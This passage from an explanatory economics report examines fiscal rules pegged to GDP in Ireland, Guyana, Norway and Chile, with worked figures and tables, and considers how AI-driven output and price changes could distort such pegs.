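Modified GNI, written GNI*, removes three items from GNI. The amounts for 2025 come from the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

| | Billion euros, 2025 |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Minus net income paid abroad | 172.4 |
| **GNI** | **430.0** |
| Minus depreciation on intellectual property and imported research | 69.4 |
| Minus net income of redomiciled companies | 16.3 |
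| Minus depreciation on leased aircraft | 10.3 |
| **GNI*** | **334.0** |

Redomiciled companies have moved their legal headquarters to Ireland but do little there. They receive profits from subsidiaries around the world, and the profits they have not yet paid out to shareholders count as Irish income. The CSO describes what remains in GNI* as mainly wages, the profits of Irish-owned businesses and taxes.

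GNI* was 55.4 percent of GDP in 2025, down from 57.2 percent in 2024. The next table compares real growth in both unusual years. Net national income is GNI minus all depreciation.

| Real growth | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| GNI | 13.7% | 0.9% |
| GNI* | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Net national income | −0.7% | 6.2% |

GNI overstated residents' income in 2015 and understated it in 2025, when depreciation on intellectual property fell by 15 billion euros. The CSO also lowered its estimate of 2025 GDP growth from 12.3 percent in March 2026 to 8.0 percent in July.

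### What the jump did to the EU budget, aid and debt

About three quarters of Ireland's contribution to the EU budget depends on its share of the EU's GNI. In July 2016 the government told the Oireachtas (2016) that the new figures would add about 380 million euros to the 2017 contribution, or about 280 million after other changes that reduced the bill. This net increase is 14 percent of the 1,952 million Ireland paid in 2015. The Irish Times' *EU says Ireland cannot negotiate a discount on budget bill* reported that the EU refused to make an exception, and that two economists expected extra corporation tax to offset much of the cost. By October 2017 the government was forecasting contributions of 2,300 million for 2017 and 2,650 million for 2018 (Oireachtas, 2017). GNI-based payments cover whatever the EU's other revenue does not, so other members pay less when Ireland pays more.

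The 0.7 percent aid target is also a share of GNI. Meeting it would have cost Ireland 1.15 billion euros in 2014 and 1.41 billion in 2015. If Ireland had given 1.15 billion in both years, its ratio would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.57 percent, and it would have looked less generous. In 2025, 0.7 percent of GNI was 3.0 billion euros, or 0.9 percent of GNI*.

The new GDP figures lowered Ireland's debt ratio without any repayment of debt. *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016), from the government news service MerrionStreet, reports that the government cut its estimate of 2016 debt from 88 to 80 percent of GDP when the figures came out. The state owed 210 billion euros at the end of 2025, which is 35 percent of GDP but 63 percent of GNI* on the CSO's July 2026 figures.

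EU rules limit debt to 60 percent of GDP and deficits to 3 percent. Ireland meets these limits easily, because 3 percent of its GDP is 5.4 percent of its GNI*. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, applies a stricter test that uses GNI* and excludes the corporation tax that the finance ministry considers a windfall. In its *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026), excluding the windfall turns the surplus of 8.7 billion euros expected for 2026 into a deficit of 11.3 billion, which is 3.1 percent of GNI* but only about 1.7 percent of GDP. Ireland therefore exceeds the deficit limit only if the test both uses GNI* and excludes the windfall.

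### The Future Ireland Fund

Ireland created the Future Ireland Fund in 2024 to save part of this windfall for later costs such as those of an aging population. The *Future Ireland Fund and Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund Act 2024* requires the finance minister to pay in 0.8 percent of GDP every year from 2024 to 2035, using GDP from two years earlier. The 2027 payment, based on 2025 GDP, is 4.8 billion euros. Governments may not withdraw money before 2041.

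GDP is an odd basis for payments into the Future Ireland Fund, because Irish statisticians created GNI* as a substitute for it. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *The Future Ireland Fund* (2023) calls the choice "a little surprising" but explains that GDP is close to the tax base for corporation tax. GNI* would be steadier but is less closely linked to that tax. Tying payments to the windfall itself would be more direct, but nobody can say exactly how much of the tax is windfall. The finance minister told an Oireachtas committee (2024) that paying in 0.8 percent of GDP would save just under half of the expected windfall.

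In 2025 the fund received only 4.1 billion euros, 22 percent of that year's estimated windfall of 18.4 billion. The watchdog had warned in 2023 that windfalls could grow faster than GDP and that the rule, which ties contributions to GDP, would not capture the difference. By the end of 2025 the state had paid in 12.5 billion euros, including 4.3 billion from an older reserve, according to *Future Ireland Funds*, a publication of the NTMA, the agency that manages the money. The fund earned only 2.2 percent in 2025 because it held cash and short-term government bonds. Since January 2026 the agency has been moving it toward a portfolio with 80 percent in shares.

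The payments depend on how well a few companies do. *More Revenue and More Concentration* (Cronin, 2025) shows that corporation tax rose from 4 percent of tax revenue in 1984 to 29 percent in 2024. *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026) reports that three corporate groups paid 43 percent of corporation tax in 2025. If one of them left, tax revenue would fall at once, but the sum due to the fund would still be based on the old GDP for another two years. The law lets the minister halve the payment if the economy or the public finances deteriorate, and stop it if they deteriorate significantly.

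So far the rule has held. In August 2026 the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026) saw no deterioration and advised against any reduction in payments, but warned that after 2027 the state would have to borrow to make them because the government spends most of the windfall. The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the government plans to spend about six of every seven euros of corporation tax. The council expects a surplus of 1.6 billion euros in 2029, when roughly 5 billion is due to the fund. The law fixes the payments into the fund but doesn't require the government to save overall, so the government can borrow to make them. Such borrowing adds as much to its debt as to its assets, and the government gains only if the fund's shares earn more than the interest on the debt.

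### When output follows the owner of a model

An AI model is intellectual property, and a company can sell one to a foreign subsidiary as easily as it can sell a patent. If an Irish subsidiary owned the model, Ireland would record subscriptions paid by Italian firms as exports, even if the computers were in Texas. Rent on leased chips could be recorded in the leasing company's country, as it is for aircraft.

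Countries that use foreign AI could lose measured output. Suppose a firm produces 100 euros of value added, with 50 going to wages and 50 to profit. It then replaces its workers with a foreign model that costs 30 euros. Its sales are unchanged, but its contribution to domestic GDP falls to 70, and the other 30 is counted in the GDP of the country where the model's owner is registered. Domestic GDP recovers only if the workers find other jobs.

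A commitment pegged to GDP would rise when a company moved legal ownership of its intellectual property into the country. Ireland's nominal GDP rose by 35 percent in 2015, while its nominal GNI* rose by 9 percent. If Ireland had used Italy's pension formula, which credits accounts with average GDP growth over five years, that gap would have made workers' balances 23 percent larger by 2020 than if the formula had used GNI*. If the intellectual property then left the country, anyone who had retired in the meantime would keep the larger pension for life.

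Misplaced output of this kind changes only countries' shares of world GDP. GNI* corrects for the assets that distorted Ireland's figures, but it does not deduct depreciation on chips. Net national income excludes all depreciation, so it would not need a new deduction for each new kind of asset, but it still includes the undistributed profits of redomiciled companies.

### Income that belongs to foreigners

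GDP can also mislead when production does take place in the country. A foreign-owned data center in Ireland uses Irish land and electricity, so its output belongs in Irish GDP, but the profit belongs to the owners. Net payments abroad equaled 29 percent of Irish GDP in 2025.

GNI excludes a foreign company's profit but includes the depreciation of its assets, which could be large for chips because they soon become obsolete. If a foreign company installs chips worth 10 billion euros and replaces them every five years, GNI includes 2 billion euros a year of depreciation that no resident receives as income.

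Whether a state can afford a GDP peg in these conditions depends on its taxes. Ireland taxes multinationals' profits before they leave the country, so it has been able to pay 0.8 percent of a GDP that mostly isn't its residents' income. A country that collected nothing on foreign-owned AI, as in one scenario from Bastani and colleagues, would have the same commitment without the matching revenue.

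### Goods that get better and cheaper

Even if all output were recorded in the right country and the income from it went to residents, statisticians would still have to separate changes in quantity from changes in price. This is hard for AI because each new model can do more than the last and the price of a given task falls quickly.

In a hypothetical economy, annual output is 1,000 billion euros, made up of 990 billion in ordinary goods and 10 billion in AI services. AI performs 1 billion tasks at 10 euros each. A year later it performs 20 billion tasks at 1 euro each, and nothing else has changed. AI revenue has doubled to 20 billion euros, which raises nominal GDP by 1 percent to 1,010 billion. Real growth depends on how statisticians value the tasks.

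| How statisticians value AI tasks | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| They miss the fall in price | 1.0% |
| At the second year's prices | 1.9% |
| At a geometric average of both results, the American method | 10.1% |
| At the first year's prices, the European method | 19.0% |
| At the first year's prices, with each new task counted as twice as good | 39.0% |

The same events could thus count as stagnation or explosive growth. A law that took effect once real growth passed 30 percent would depend on whether an official thought the new model was twice as good as the old one.

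Budgets set as a share of GDP avoid this problem because they use nominal GDP, which rises by 1 percent in every row. But they could also miss most of the boom. A school whose budget grew by 1 percent could hire 1 percent more teachers at unchanged wages, or buy ten times as many AI tasks as before with the same money. A consumer price index based on the first year's purchases would fall by 0.9 percent, and so would a pension indexed to it, even for someone who never used AI.

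The two kinds of price index diverged in Ireland in 2025. The CSO (2026) reports that the average price of everything in GDP fell by 0.7 percent that year, while consumer prices rose by about 2 percent. In 2024, the average price of everything in GDP had risen by 4.1 percent.

Free services are harder still, because they have no price to adjust. Researchers at Stanford University are developing a measure called GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. They ask tens of thousands of people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service. Avinash Collis, who helped create the measure, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *GDP-B* (2025) that generative AI gave consumers about $50 billion in benefits in 2024, when its effect on GDP was not yet visible. The method works poorly for essentials such as health care, because people can hardly name a sum they would accept to go without them.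 GDP-B would also be a risky index for pensions or public services. People pay no tax on the value they get from a free chatbot, so a budget that rose with GDP-B could outgrow the revenue that pays for it.

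## Guyana, where oil has multiplied GDP since 2019

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, started to produce far more, unlike Ireland, where GDP jumped in 2015 because companies moved their property on paper. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off Guyana's coast in December 2019, and over the next six years real GDP grew by an average of about 36 percent a year. No other recent case comes as close to explosive growth in a whole economy, although most of the growth came from offshore oil.

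### Two growth rates

In 2019 the economy grew by about 5 percent. The table shows real growth since then, with the oil industry and without it.

| | Total GDP | Non-oil GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 43% | −7% |
| 2021 | 20% | 5% |
| 2022 | 63% | 12% |
| 2023 | 34% | 12% |
| 2024 | 44% | 13% |
| 2025 | 19% | 14% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), and those for earlier years are rounded official estimates. The total for 2025 is the IMF's latest estimate, reported in Ignite News' *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana’s economy, IMF says* (2026). The non-oil figure for that year comes from the World Bank's *Guyana*, which in April 2026 had put total growth at only 15.4 percent. Growth has since sped up again, reaching 33.3 percent in the first half of 2026 according to the president, as reported in Ruiz's *Guyana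 Economy Grew 33.3% in First Half of 2026, Ali Says* (2026).

Over the six years in the table, real GDP grew more than sixfold, while the non-oil economy, where most Guyanese work, grew by a little under 60 percent. GDP in current US dollars rose only about fivefold, from 5.2 billion to 26.4 billion. The real increase is larger because real GDP values each barrel at its 2012 price, when oil was more expensive.

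### How the companies and the state divide the oil

Under a contract signed in 2016, the companies pay the state a royalty of 2 percent. They may keep up to 75 percent of the oil to recover their costs, and they split the remainder equally with the state. As long as costs take up the full 75 percent, the state's share of the oil is

2 + (100 − 75)/2 = 14.5 percent

The state's share rises once the companies have recovered their investment. In 2025 the state received 2.47 billion US dollars, according to Kaieteur News' *‘Govt. must pay $170,000 extra cash grant to citizens’* (2026). That was about 9.50 dollars for each of the 261 million barrels produced, and 9.4 percent of GDP.

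The state's share also depends on whether the companies report their costs correctly, since each dollar wrongly claimed can take 50 cents from the state. Kaieteur News' *IMF urges Govt. to tighten oversight of oil spending, resolve outstanding audits* (2026) reports that auditors disputed 214 million dollars of the costs claimed for 1999 to 2017. More than five years later, the two sides have not agreed on an expert to settle the dispute.

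As in Ireland, much of Guyana's GDP is not residents' income. In 2023, non-oil output was 43 percent of GDP and the state's oil revenue was just under 10 percent, so roughly 53 percent reached Guyanese residents. By 2025 that share was about 46 percent, based on the IMF's projection of non-oil GDP. Both estimates omit the wages of Guyanese oil workers and include the profits that foreigners earn in other industries.

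### The Natural Resource Fund's formula

The state's oil revenue goes into the Natural Resource Fund, and parliament approves each year's withdrawal. The law caps withdrawals based on the previous year's deposits, unlike rules based on a fund's expected return. Under the 2021 law, the government could withdraw all of the first 500 million US dollars deposited, 75 percent of the next 500 million, 50 percent of the third and 25 percent of the fourth. Beyond 2 billion, each dollar deposited raised the ceiling by a few cents.

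In early 2024 the government proposed a more generous formula, which parliament passed. It allows withdrawals of all of the first billion and 95 percent of the second, with lower percentages after that. The fund had received 1,617 million dollars in 2023, which gives these ceilings for 2024:

| Part of the 2023 deposits | 2021 formula | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
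| Second $500 million | $375 million | $500 million |
| Third $500 million | $250 million | $475 million |
| Remaining $117 million | $29 million | $111 million |
| **Ceiling** | **$1,154 million** | **$1,586 million** |

The totals match those reported by Kaieteur News (2024). *Withdrawal from the Natural Resource Fund* (2024), a statement by Guyana's Ministry of Finance, reports that parliament approved the full $1,586 million. The first formula thus lasted two years. Its thresholds were fixed sums in dollars, so as revenue grew, the government could spend a shrinking share of it. This helped the country save, but it also gave the government a growing reason to change the law.

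The new formula cannot by itself empty the fund, because it never releases more than the previous year's deposits. The opposition warned that it would, and a columnist replied in Guyana Times' *NRF amended withdrawal rule* that forecasts of future deposits disproved this, but the limit holds whatever the forecasts. The formula still saves very little. If deposits stayed at 2 billion dollars a year, the government could spend 1.95 billion of that, compared with 1.25 billion under the old formula.

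The one-year delay matters more, because the ceiling for 2026 depends on deposits in 2025, when oil was cheaper. A war in the Middle East pushed the oil price from about 71 dollars a barrel in February 2026 to more than 144 in April, and the government now expects deposits of 6.5 billion dollars this year, more than twice its first forecast. Yet Mendoza (2026), in *Guyana's Oil Fund Passes a Turning Point as Withdrawals Fall*, reports that this year's withdrawal is the first to be smaller than the one before. The oil money available to the budget therefore fell this year, even though the economy grew by a third in six months.

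The formula limits withdrawals but not spending. In November 2026 the government asked parliament for another 89.8 billion Guyana dollars (about 430 million US dollars), its second request since July, according to Kaieteur News' *Govt. returns to house for additional $89.8B* (2026). Together the two requests raise planned spending for the year by 9 percent, to 1.7 trillion Guyana dollars. Public debt had already risen from 24 to 29 percent of GDP in 2025, even though the economy was growing fast.

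### Roads, pensions and cash grants

Guyana's government grew rapidly without taking a larger share of GDP. The next table uses IMF figures to compare 2023 and 2024. The last column adjusts for consumer prices.

| | Share of GDP | Share of non-oil GDP | Real increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | 10.8% → 10.1% | 25.1% → 28.9% | 32% |
| Capital spending | 12.0% → 12.6% | 27.7% → 36.0% | 49% |
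| All spending | 22.8% → 22.6% | 52.7% → 64.9% | 41% |

Public spending rose by 12 percentage points of non-oil GDP in a single year, though it barely changed as a share of total GDP. The non-oil measure matters because that part of the economy has to supply the builders, teachers and cement. Most of the increase went on capital projects, such as roads, bridges and power plants.

The old-age pension is not indexed. The government sets a flat amount in the budget. The monthly payment doubled from 20,500 Guyana dollars in 2019 to 41,000 (about 197 US dollars) in 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth over the same period, so the pension's real value grew by about 65 percent, slightly more than the non-oil economy. But the pension fell by nearly three quarters relative to real GDP. The November request includes 10 billion Guyana dollars more for pensions and public assistance.

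The government also pays cash grants. In 2026 every adult is due 100,000 Guyana dollars (about 480 US dollars), at a total cost of 73.6 billion Guyana dollars, which is 1.3 percent of 2025 GDP or 3.7 percent of non-oil GDP. Christopher Ram, an accountant and lawyer, wants to make the grant a fixed share of oil revenue. He points out that the total equals 14.3 percent of the oil money deposited in 2025, which determined the 2026 withdrawal. The same share of the deposits expected in 2026 would give each adult about 270,000 Guyana dollars, so Ram wants the government to pay another 170,000 before the end of the year.

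Under Ram's proposal, the grant could never cost more than the oil brings in, but household income would become as unstable as the oil price. If deposits returned to their 2025 level, the grant would fall from 270,000 back to 100,000 dollars. Families could treat it as a bonus, but they could not rely on it for rent or food the way they can rely on a pension.

### A social budget fixed at its 2019 share

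Suppose that in 2019 Guyana had spent an illustrative 10 percent of GDP, or about 520 million US dollars, on health, education and cash benefits. The table shows what this budget would have become by 2025 under three indexes.

| Index | Social budget in 2025 | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $0.6 billion | 2.4% |
| Non-oil GDP | $1.0 billion | 3.7% |
| Total GDP | $2.6 billion | 10% |

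If the social budget were pegged to total GDP, it would exceed all the oil money the state received in 2025. It would take more than half of the government's revenue, which was 4.8 billion dollars including withdrawals from the fund. It would also be about as large as all current spending, which was 10.1 percent of GDP in 2024 and covers much more than social programs.

The approved budget for the whole government in 2019 was about 28 percent of that year's GDP. A promise to keep spending at that share would have required 7.4 billion dollars in 2025, when actual spending was 6.3 billion. Guyana would have had to borrow much more to keep that promise, because oil made up most of GDP by then and the state collected only about a seventh of the oil's value. Pegging spending to non-oil GDP would have been easy to afford and would still have raised real spending by more than half.

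### The case for spending early

Guyana had a GDP per person of almost 32,000 dollars in 2025, but in 2022 it ranked only 95th on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The government argues that a country in this position should build first and save later. Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo says public investment will fall sharply once the schools, hospitals and roads are finished (Guyana High Commission in South Africa, *IMF endorses Guyana’s economic strategy, dismisses Dutch Disease fears, debt management concerns*, 2025).

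There is a good economic argument for this. If future Guyanese will be much richer than today's, saving for them takes money from the poorer generation. The first paved road to a region may also earn more than foreign bonds. For example, after ten years, $100 invested in roads that return 10 percent a year is worth $259, while $100 in a fund earning 4 percent is worth $148. The state could waste up to 43 percent of the money and still do better with roads. If the roads returned only 6 percent, the fund would do better once waste exceeded 17 percent. These returns are hypothetical, but they show how much the argument depends on how well the state spends the money.

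The evidence on quality is mixed. In November the public works minister told reporters that the ministry needed another 27.4 billion Guyana dollars because good weather and efficient contractors had allowed it to build more than planned. That suggests the state can build quickly, but not that it builds the right things at a fair price. In October 2026 the IMF urged the government to follow its own procurement rules more closely, publish the accounts of public enterprises on time and strengthen protection against corruption. The World Bank warns that the faster withdrawals allowed since 2024 could lead to inefficient spending and higher inflation, and make it harder for other industries to compete. This last effect is known as Dutch disease, in which an oil boom raises wages and prices at home and causes farmers and manufacturers to lose customers abroad.

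Inflation has stayed low so far. Consumer prices rose 2.7 percent in 2024 and 3.5 percent in 2025, although food prices rose 6.6 percent in 2025, which hurts poor households most. The boom adds little to demand inside Guyana until the government spends its oil revenue, and the country imports much of what it buys. The IMF sees no clear signs of overheating but says strong wage growth needs watching.

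Guyana has no recent poverty data, so nobody can say how much the boom has reduced poverty. A labor survey from late 2024 shows some improvement in employment, but only 41 percent of women had jobs, compared with 65 percent of men. A government that doesn't know who is poor cannot easily direct money to them, which is one reason to pay every adult the same grant. The IMF would still prefer grants targeted at the poor.

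The IMF partly agrees with the government on the overall pace of spending. It considers current spending appropriate for a country with Guyana's needs, but advises closing the budget deficit by 2031 and then gradually reducing oil-funded spending over the life of the reserves. The adjustment would be large, because the 2024 deficit, excluding oil revenue and interest payments, was 38 percent of non-oil GDP. If oil prices stay high, the IMF wants the government to save more of the extra revenue. It also recommends estimating the cost of reaching specific goals in health, education and infrastructure. This would base the budget on needs, just as the proposals to replace the aid target with a goal for ending poverty would base aid on needs.

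### From oil to AI

Guyana shows that GDP can grow by more than 30 percent a year while most people's work changes slowly. An AI boom could look similar in a country that hosts foreign-owned data centers, because data centers, like oil production, employ few people. The state's revenue would depend on its tax laws and contracts, as Guyana's depends on terms it agreed to in 2016, before it had produced any oil.

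Non-oil GDP is a usable index in Guyana because statisticians can separate oil from the rest of the economy. They could not calculate a "non-AI GDP" if every farm, bank and hospital used AI, which would make AI harder to plan for in this respect. The closest substitute would probably be total wages.

Guyana's oil will also run out. Its reserves of more than 11 billion barrels would last about 42 years at the 2025 rate of production, but only 23 years at the 1.3 million barrels a day that the companies expect to be able to produce from 2027. That is a strong reason to save part of the revenue. AI systems do not use up a reserve, so a government that taxed them would have less need to save for this reason, although competition could still shrink the profits it taxed. Guyana is also too small to affect the price of oil, so selling twice as many barrels brings in about twice as much money. Companies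 that supplied twice as much AI might have to lower their prices, and revenue would then grow more slowly than output.

Guyana can use oil revenue to pay engineers, auditors and nurses, but it has to hire them from a small workforce or bring them in from abroad. If AI could do some of this work, such as designing roads and checking contractors' invoices, a government could spend a growing budget well much sooner than Guyana can.

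## Norway's and Chile's rules for spending resource revenue

Norway and Chile have each tried to stop public spending from rising and falling with commodity prices. Norway puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund and spends roughly what it expects the fund to earn. Chile bases its spending on an estimate of what the state would collect in a normal year with copper at its long-run price. Both rules save far more of a windfall than Guyana's formula, which releases most of each year's deposits the following year. Norway's rule depends on an estimate of the fund's return and Chile's on an estimate of trend growth, and both estimates hardly change from year to year in an ordinary economy.

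### How Norway's rule works

According to Skjæveland (2026), in *Handlingsregelen 25 år*, Norway spent its oil revenue before earning it in the late 1970s, and then spent it roughly as it came in until 2000. When parliament created the oil fund in 1990, finance ministry officials expected that no money would ever go into it. Revenue surged in 2000, and Skjæveland led the group of officials who drafted a rule for using it. They first called the rule a "chalk line", but dropped the name because chalk is too easy to rub out.

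The rule dates from March 2001. Over time, the government may use only the fund's expected real return, which the ministry first put at 4 percent a year and since 2017 has put at 3 percent. A finance ministry model in Tölö, Torstensen and Krogh (2025), in *Statens pensjonsfond utland og finanspolitikk på mellomlang sikt*, writes the fund's value as

F(t) = (F(t − 1) + petroleum revenue − withdrawal) × (1 + return)

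If withdrawals from Norway's oil fund match its real return, the fund keeps its purchasing power after the oil runs out, and later generations can withdraw as much as the present one. The fund invests only abroad, which Skjæveland thinks is essential because oil states that invest at home often end up using the money as a second budget for projects left out of the regular one.

The 3 percent is an average, not an annual limit. A government may withdraw more in a recession and should withdraw less in good times. After a large fall in the fund, it may adjust withdrawals over several years. The official measure of the withdrawal leaves out temporary swings in taxes and unemployment benefits. The ministry expects to transfer 466 billion kroner to the budget in 2026 but counts 579 billion as the withdrawal, mainly because a change in tax payment dates has temporarily raised revenue.

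Skjæveland reports that finance ministers from five parties have followed the rule, though others have often tried to get around it. Some proposed exempting public investment or spending abroad, and some wanted to record the cost of a lost frigate and new government offices as lending, which doesn't count as a withdrawal.

### A constant percentage of a growing fund

The figures below come from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). The ministry uses the estimated trend of mainland GDP, which excludes oil, gas and shipping, much as Guyana's non-oil GDP excludes oil.

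| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund at start of year, billion kroner | 15,761 | 19,735 | 21,258 |
| Withdrawal, billion kroner | 412 | 511 | 579 |
| Withdrawal as a share of the fund | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Withdrawal as a share of mainland GDP | 9.9% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

Norway's government proposed withdrawing 608.4 billion kroner for 2027, again 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget agreement in November added 7.4 billion kroner, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports.

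The withdrawal as a share of mainland GDP is the percentage of the fund withdrawn multiplied by the ratio of the fund to mainland GDP. Between 2024 and 2026 that ratio rose from 3.8 to 4.6. If the government had withdrawn the same percentage of the fund as in 2024, the withdrawal would still have risen from 9.9 to 12.1 percent of mainland GDP. About four fifths of the actual increase therefore came from the fund growing faster than the economy.

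The withdrawal paid for 3 percent of the state budget in 2001 and pays for about 27 percent in 2026, which makes the budget sensitive to share prices. The fund was worth more than 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 and just under 18,000 billion in April, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. If the fund permanently lost a quarter of its value, a withdrawal of 2.7 percent would shrink by about 145 billion kroner, or 3 percent of mainland GDP. Skjæveland notes that the fund is now worth more than five times the oil and gas still in the ground, so the risk to the budget now comes mostly from financial markets rather than the oil price.

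### How Norwegians have responded

Norway's largest response was to cut the rate from 4 to 3 percent in 2017. newsinenglish.no's *Bank boss had to alter annual address* reports that Øystein Olsen, then governor of the central bank, had long called for the cut. Olsen had designed the rule's main mechanism in 2001. NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule* (2025) credits research at the business school with contributing to the change.

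Governments have since stayed below even the lower figure. Apart from the pandemic years, nearly every budget of the past decade has proposed withdrawing between 2.5 and 2.8 percent. Because politicians find it easier to raise withdrawals in a crisis than to reduce them afterwards, they have to take less in normal years to average 3 percent over time. The ministry has estimated the right figure for normal years at about 2.7 percent. The model in Tölö and colleagues supports this kind of estimate by simulating thousands of paths for share prices, interest rates, oil revenue and unemployment.

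Norway's Liberal Party wants a tighter rule that would limit withdrawals to 2.5 percent of the fund and 25 percent of state spending, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Venstre vil ha strengere handlingsregel*. Its deputy leader, Sveinung Rotevatn, argues that the fund has grown so large that 3 percent no longer restrains anyone. On the revised figures for 2026, the first limit would have allowed withdrawals of about 531 billion kroner and the second about 548 billion, compared with the 579 billion in the budget.

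An official panel of economists has suggested that the government examine a cash-flow rule instead, according to IPE, a magazine about pension funds. Such a rule would tie spending to the fund's interest and dividends, which move less than share prices. The ministry expects these to total 428 billion kroner in 2026, or 2 percent of the fund, so switching at once would require large savings elsewhere. In February 2026 the panel was still asking for a thorough review of how to apply the rule. Finanspolitikkutvalget's *Utvalgets pressemelding 2026* (2026) also criticizes that year's budget agreement for counting more than 5 billion kroner of one-off revenue and reversed loss provisions, which it considers contrary to the rule's intention.

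Skjæveland would keep the link between the fund's value and spending because voters understand it and it helps politicians resist demands for money when share prices soar. Skjæveland also doubts that any numerical rule could suit every shock. But a rule with this much discretion depends on politicians choosing to leave money unspent, which has been easier while the fund was growing.

### Chile's structural balance

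Chile introduced its rule in 2001. The state owns Codelco, one of the world's largest copper producers, and taxes private mines, so revenue depends heavily on the copper price. The government estimates structural revenue, meaning what it would collect if output were at its trend and copper at its long-run price. In simplified form,

structural revenue = T × (Y\*/Y) + copper revenue at the reference price

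where T is tax revenue from outside mining, Y is output and Y\* is trend output. The actual formula raises the ratio Y\*/Y to a power slightly above 1, because tax revenue swings a little more than output. Spending may equal structural revenue minus the target surplus, or plus the target deficit.

Two panels of outside experts supply the main inputs. One forecasts labor, investment and productivity, which the budget office uses to calculate trend output. Each member of the other forecasts the average copper price over the next ten years, and the office drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. This makes it harder for a finance minister to use an optimistic forecast to justify more spending.

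In 2007, copper sold for an average of about 3.23 dollars a pound, while the reference price in the budget was 1.21 dollars. Codelco produced about 1.6 million tonnes, or 3.5 billion pounds. In rounded figures, the part of its revenue that the rule treated as temporary was

3.5 billion × (3.23 − 1.21) = 7.1 billion dollars

This was about 4 percent of GDP. Temporary taxes from private mines added to it. Output was close to its trend, so the correction for other taxes was small. The state ended the year with a surplus of about 8 percent of GDP, although its target was a structural surplus of only 1 percent. Chile put much of this money into a stabilization fund, which held about $20 billion at the end of 2008. The government withdrew about $9 billion in 2009 to fight the recession.

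### When the experts misjudge the trend

The copper panel was slow to recognize how long the boom would last. Its reference price was 88 cents for the 2004 budget and did not reach 3 dollars until the 2012 budget. In hindsight, Chile saved more in the early years than its rule required, and the extra savings helped when the financial crisis came. The panel later overestimated the price, setting it at 2.98 dollars for 2016, when copper averaged about 2.20. The finance minister called the experts back early that year, and they lowered their estimate to 2.57.

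The estimates of trend growth fell even faster. The experts estimated 4.8 percent a year for the 2014 budget and 2.6 percent for the 2018 budget. Errors in these estimates accumulate because the formula uses the level of trend output. If the experts overestimate growth by 2 percentage points a year for five years, their estimate of trend output will be 10 percent too high. With taxes at 18 percent of GDP, the government then overestimates structural revenue by 1.8 percent of GDP and borrows that amount while believing that it is following the rule.

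Chile stayed close to its targets until 2008. In 2009 it missed its target of structural balance by about 3 percent of GDP, according to a later official recalculation. Since then, governments have mostly aimed to reduce the structural deficit gradually, but have often postponed the reduction. In 2024 the target was a deficit of 1.9 percent of GDP, but the result was more than 3 percent, largely because revenue fell short of the forecast. Public debt rose from about 4 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 42 percent in 2024.

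Chile's rule began as a voluntary government commitment. Since 2006 the law has required each president to announce a target, but it sets no penalty for missing the target. Chile created an independent fiscal council in 2019 to monitor the calculations. A 2024 law adds a debt target to the structural one, defines when a government may suspend the targets and requires it to explain how it will return to them. The experts now exclude mining when they estimate trend output, which separates ordinary tax revenue more cleanly from copper revenue.

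### Recognizing an explosive boom in time

Chile's method would be hardest to apply at the start of an explosive boom. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, automating all cognitive labor with infinitely productive machines raises GDP once, by 18 percent. If an economy had just grown by 18 percent, that year's output figures would not show whether it was finishing such a step or beginning a long acceleration. The copper panel took eight budgets to raise its price from 88 cents to 3 dollars, and in eight years of 30 percent growth, output would multiply by eight.

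Suppose that output starts at 100 and that the state has no copper revenue, only taxes, which start at 18 and grow in step with output. Output then grows by 30 percent a year for two years, but the experts keep their estimate of trend growth at 2 percent. Output rises by 69 percent to 169 and taxes reach 30.4, while structural revenue is only 18.7. The state saves the other 11.7, which is 7 percent of GDP. If wages have meanwhile risen by 10 percent a year, a school whose budget grows with structural revenue can employ 14 percent fewer teachers than before.

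Now suppose that the experts accept the boom after two years and raise trend growth to 30 percent, just as output stops growing. In the following year structural revenue is 39.5 but actual taxes are still 30.4, so a government aiming for structural balance borrows 5.4 percent of GDP. If the experts take another year to correct their estimate, borrowing rises to 12.4 percent of GDP. When experts recognize a real boom too late, the state can spend the savings afterwards, although pupils don't get back the years of schooling they missed. If they accept a false boom, the state is left with debt and staff it cannot pay. A cautious panel is therefore sensible, provided that the government can release part of the savings before the experts recognize a boom.

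The formula also assumes a stable relationship between output and taxes. If AI shifted income from workers to lightly taxed owners of capital, as in the European model of Bastani and colleagues, the formula would overstate structural revenue even if the experts estimated trend output correctly. They would also have to forecast labor's share of income.

### Norway's fund in an explosive boom

Norway does not need to estimate trend output to value its fund, but the fund and the Norwegian economy could grow at very different rates. The next table illustrates this over ten years, with the annual withdrawal starting at 12.6 percent of mainland GDP and staying at 2.7 percent of the fund. All rates are real, and the table assumes no new oil money comes in.

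| Ten-year scenario | Growth of mainland GDP | Return on the fund | Withdrawal as a share of mainland GDP after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decade | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Boom everywhere, fund gains | 30% | 35% | 14% |
| Boom abroad only, fund gains | 2% | 30% | 108% |
| Boom everywhere, fund misses it | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |

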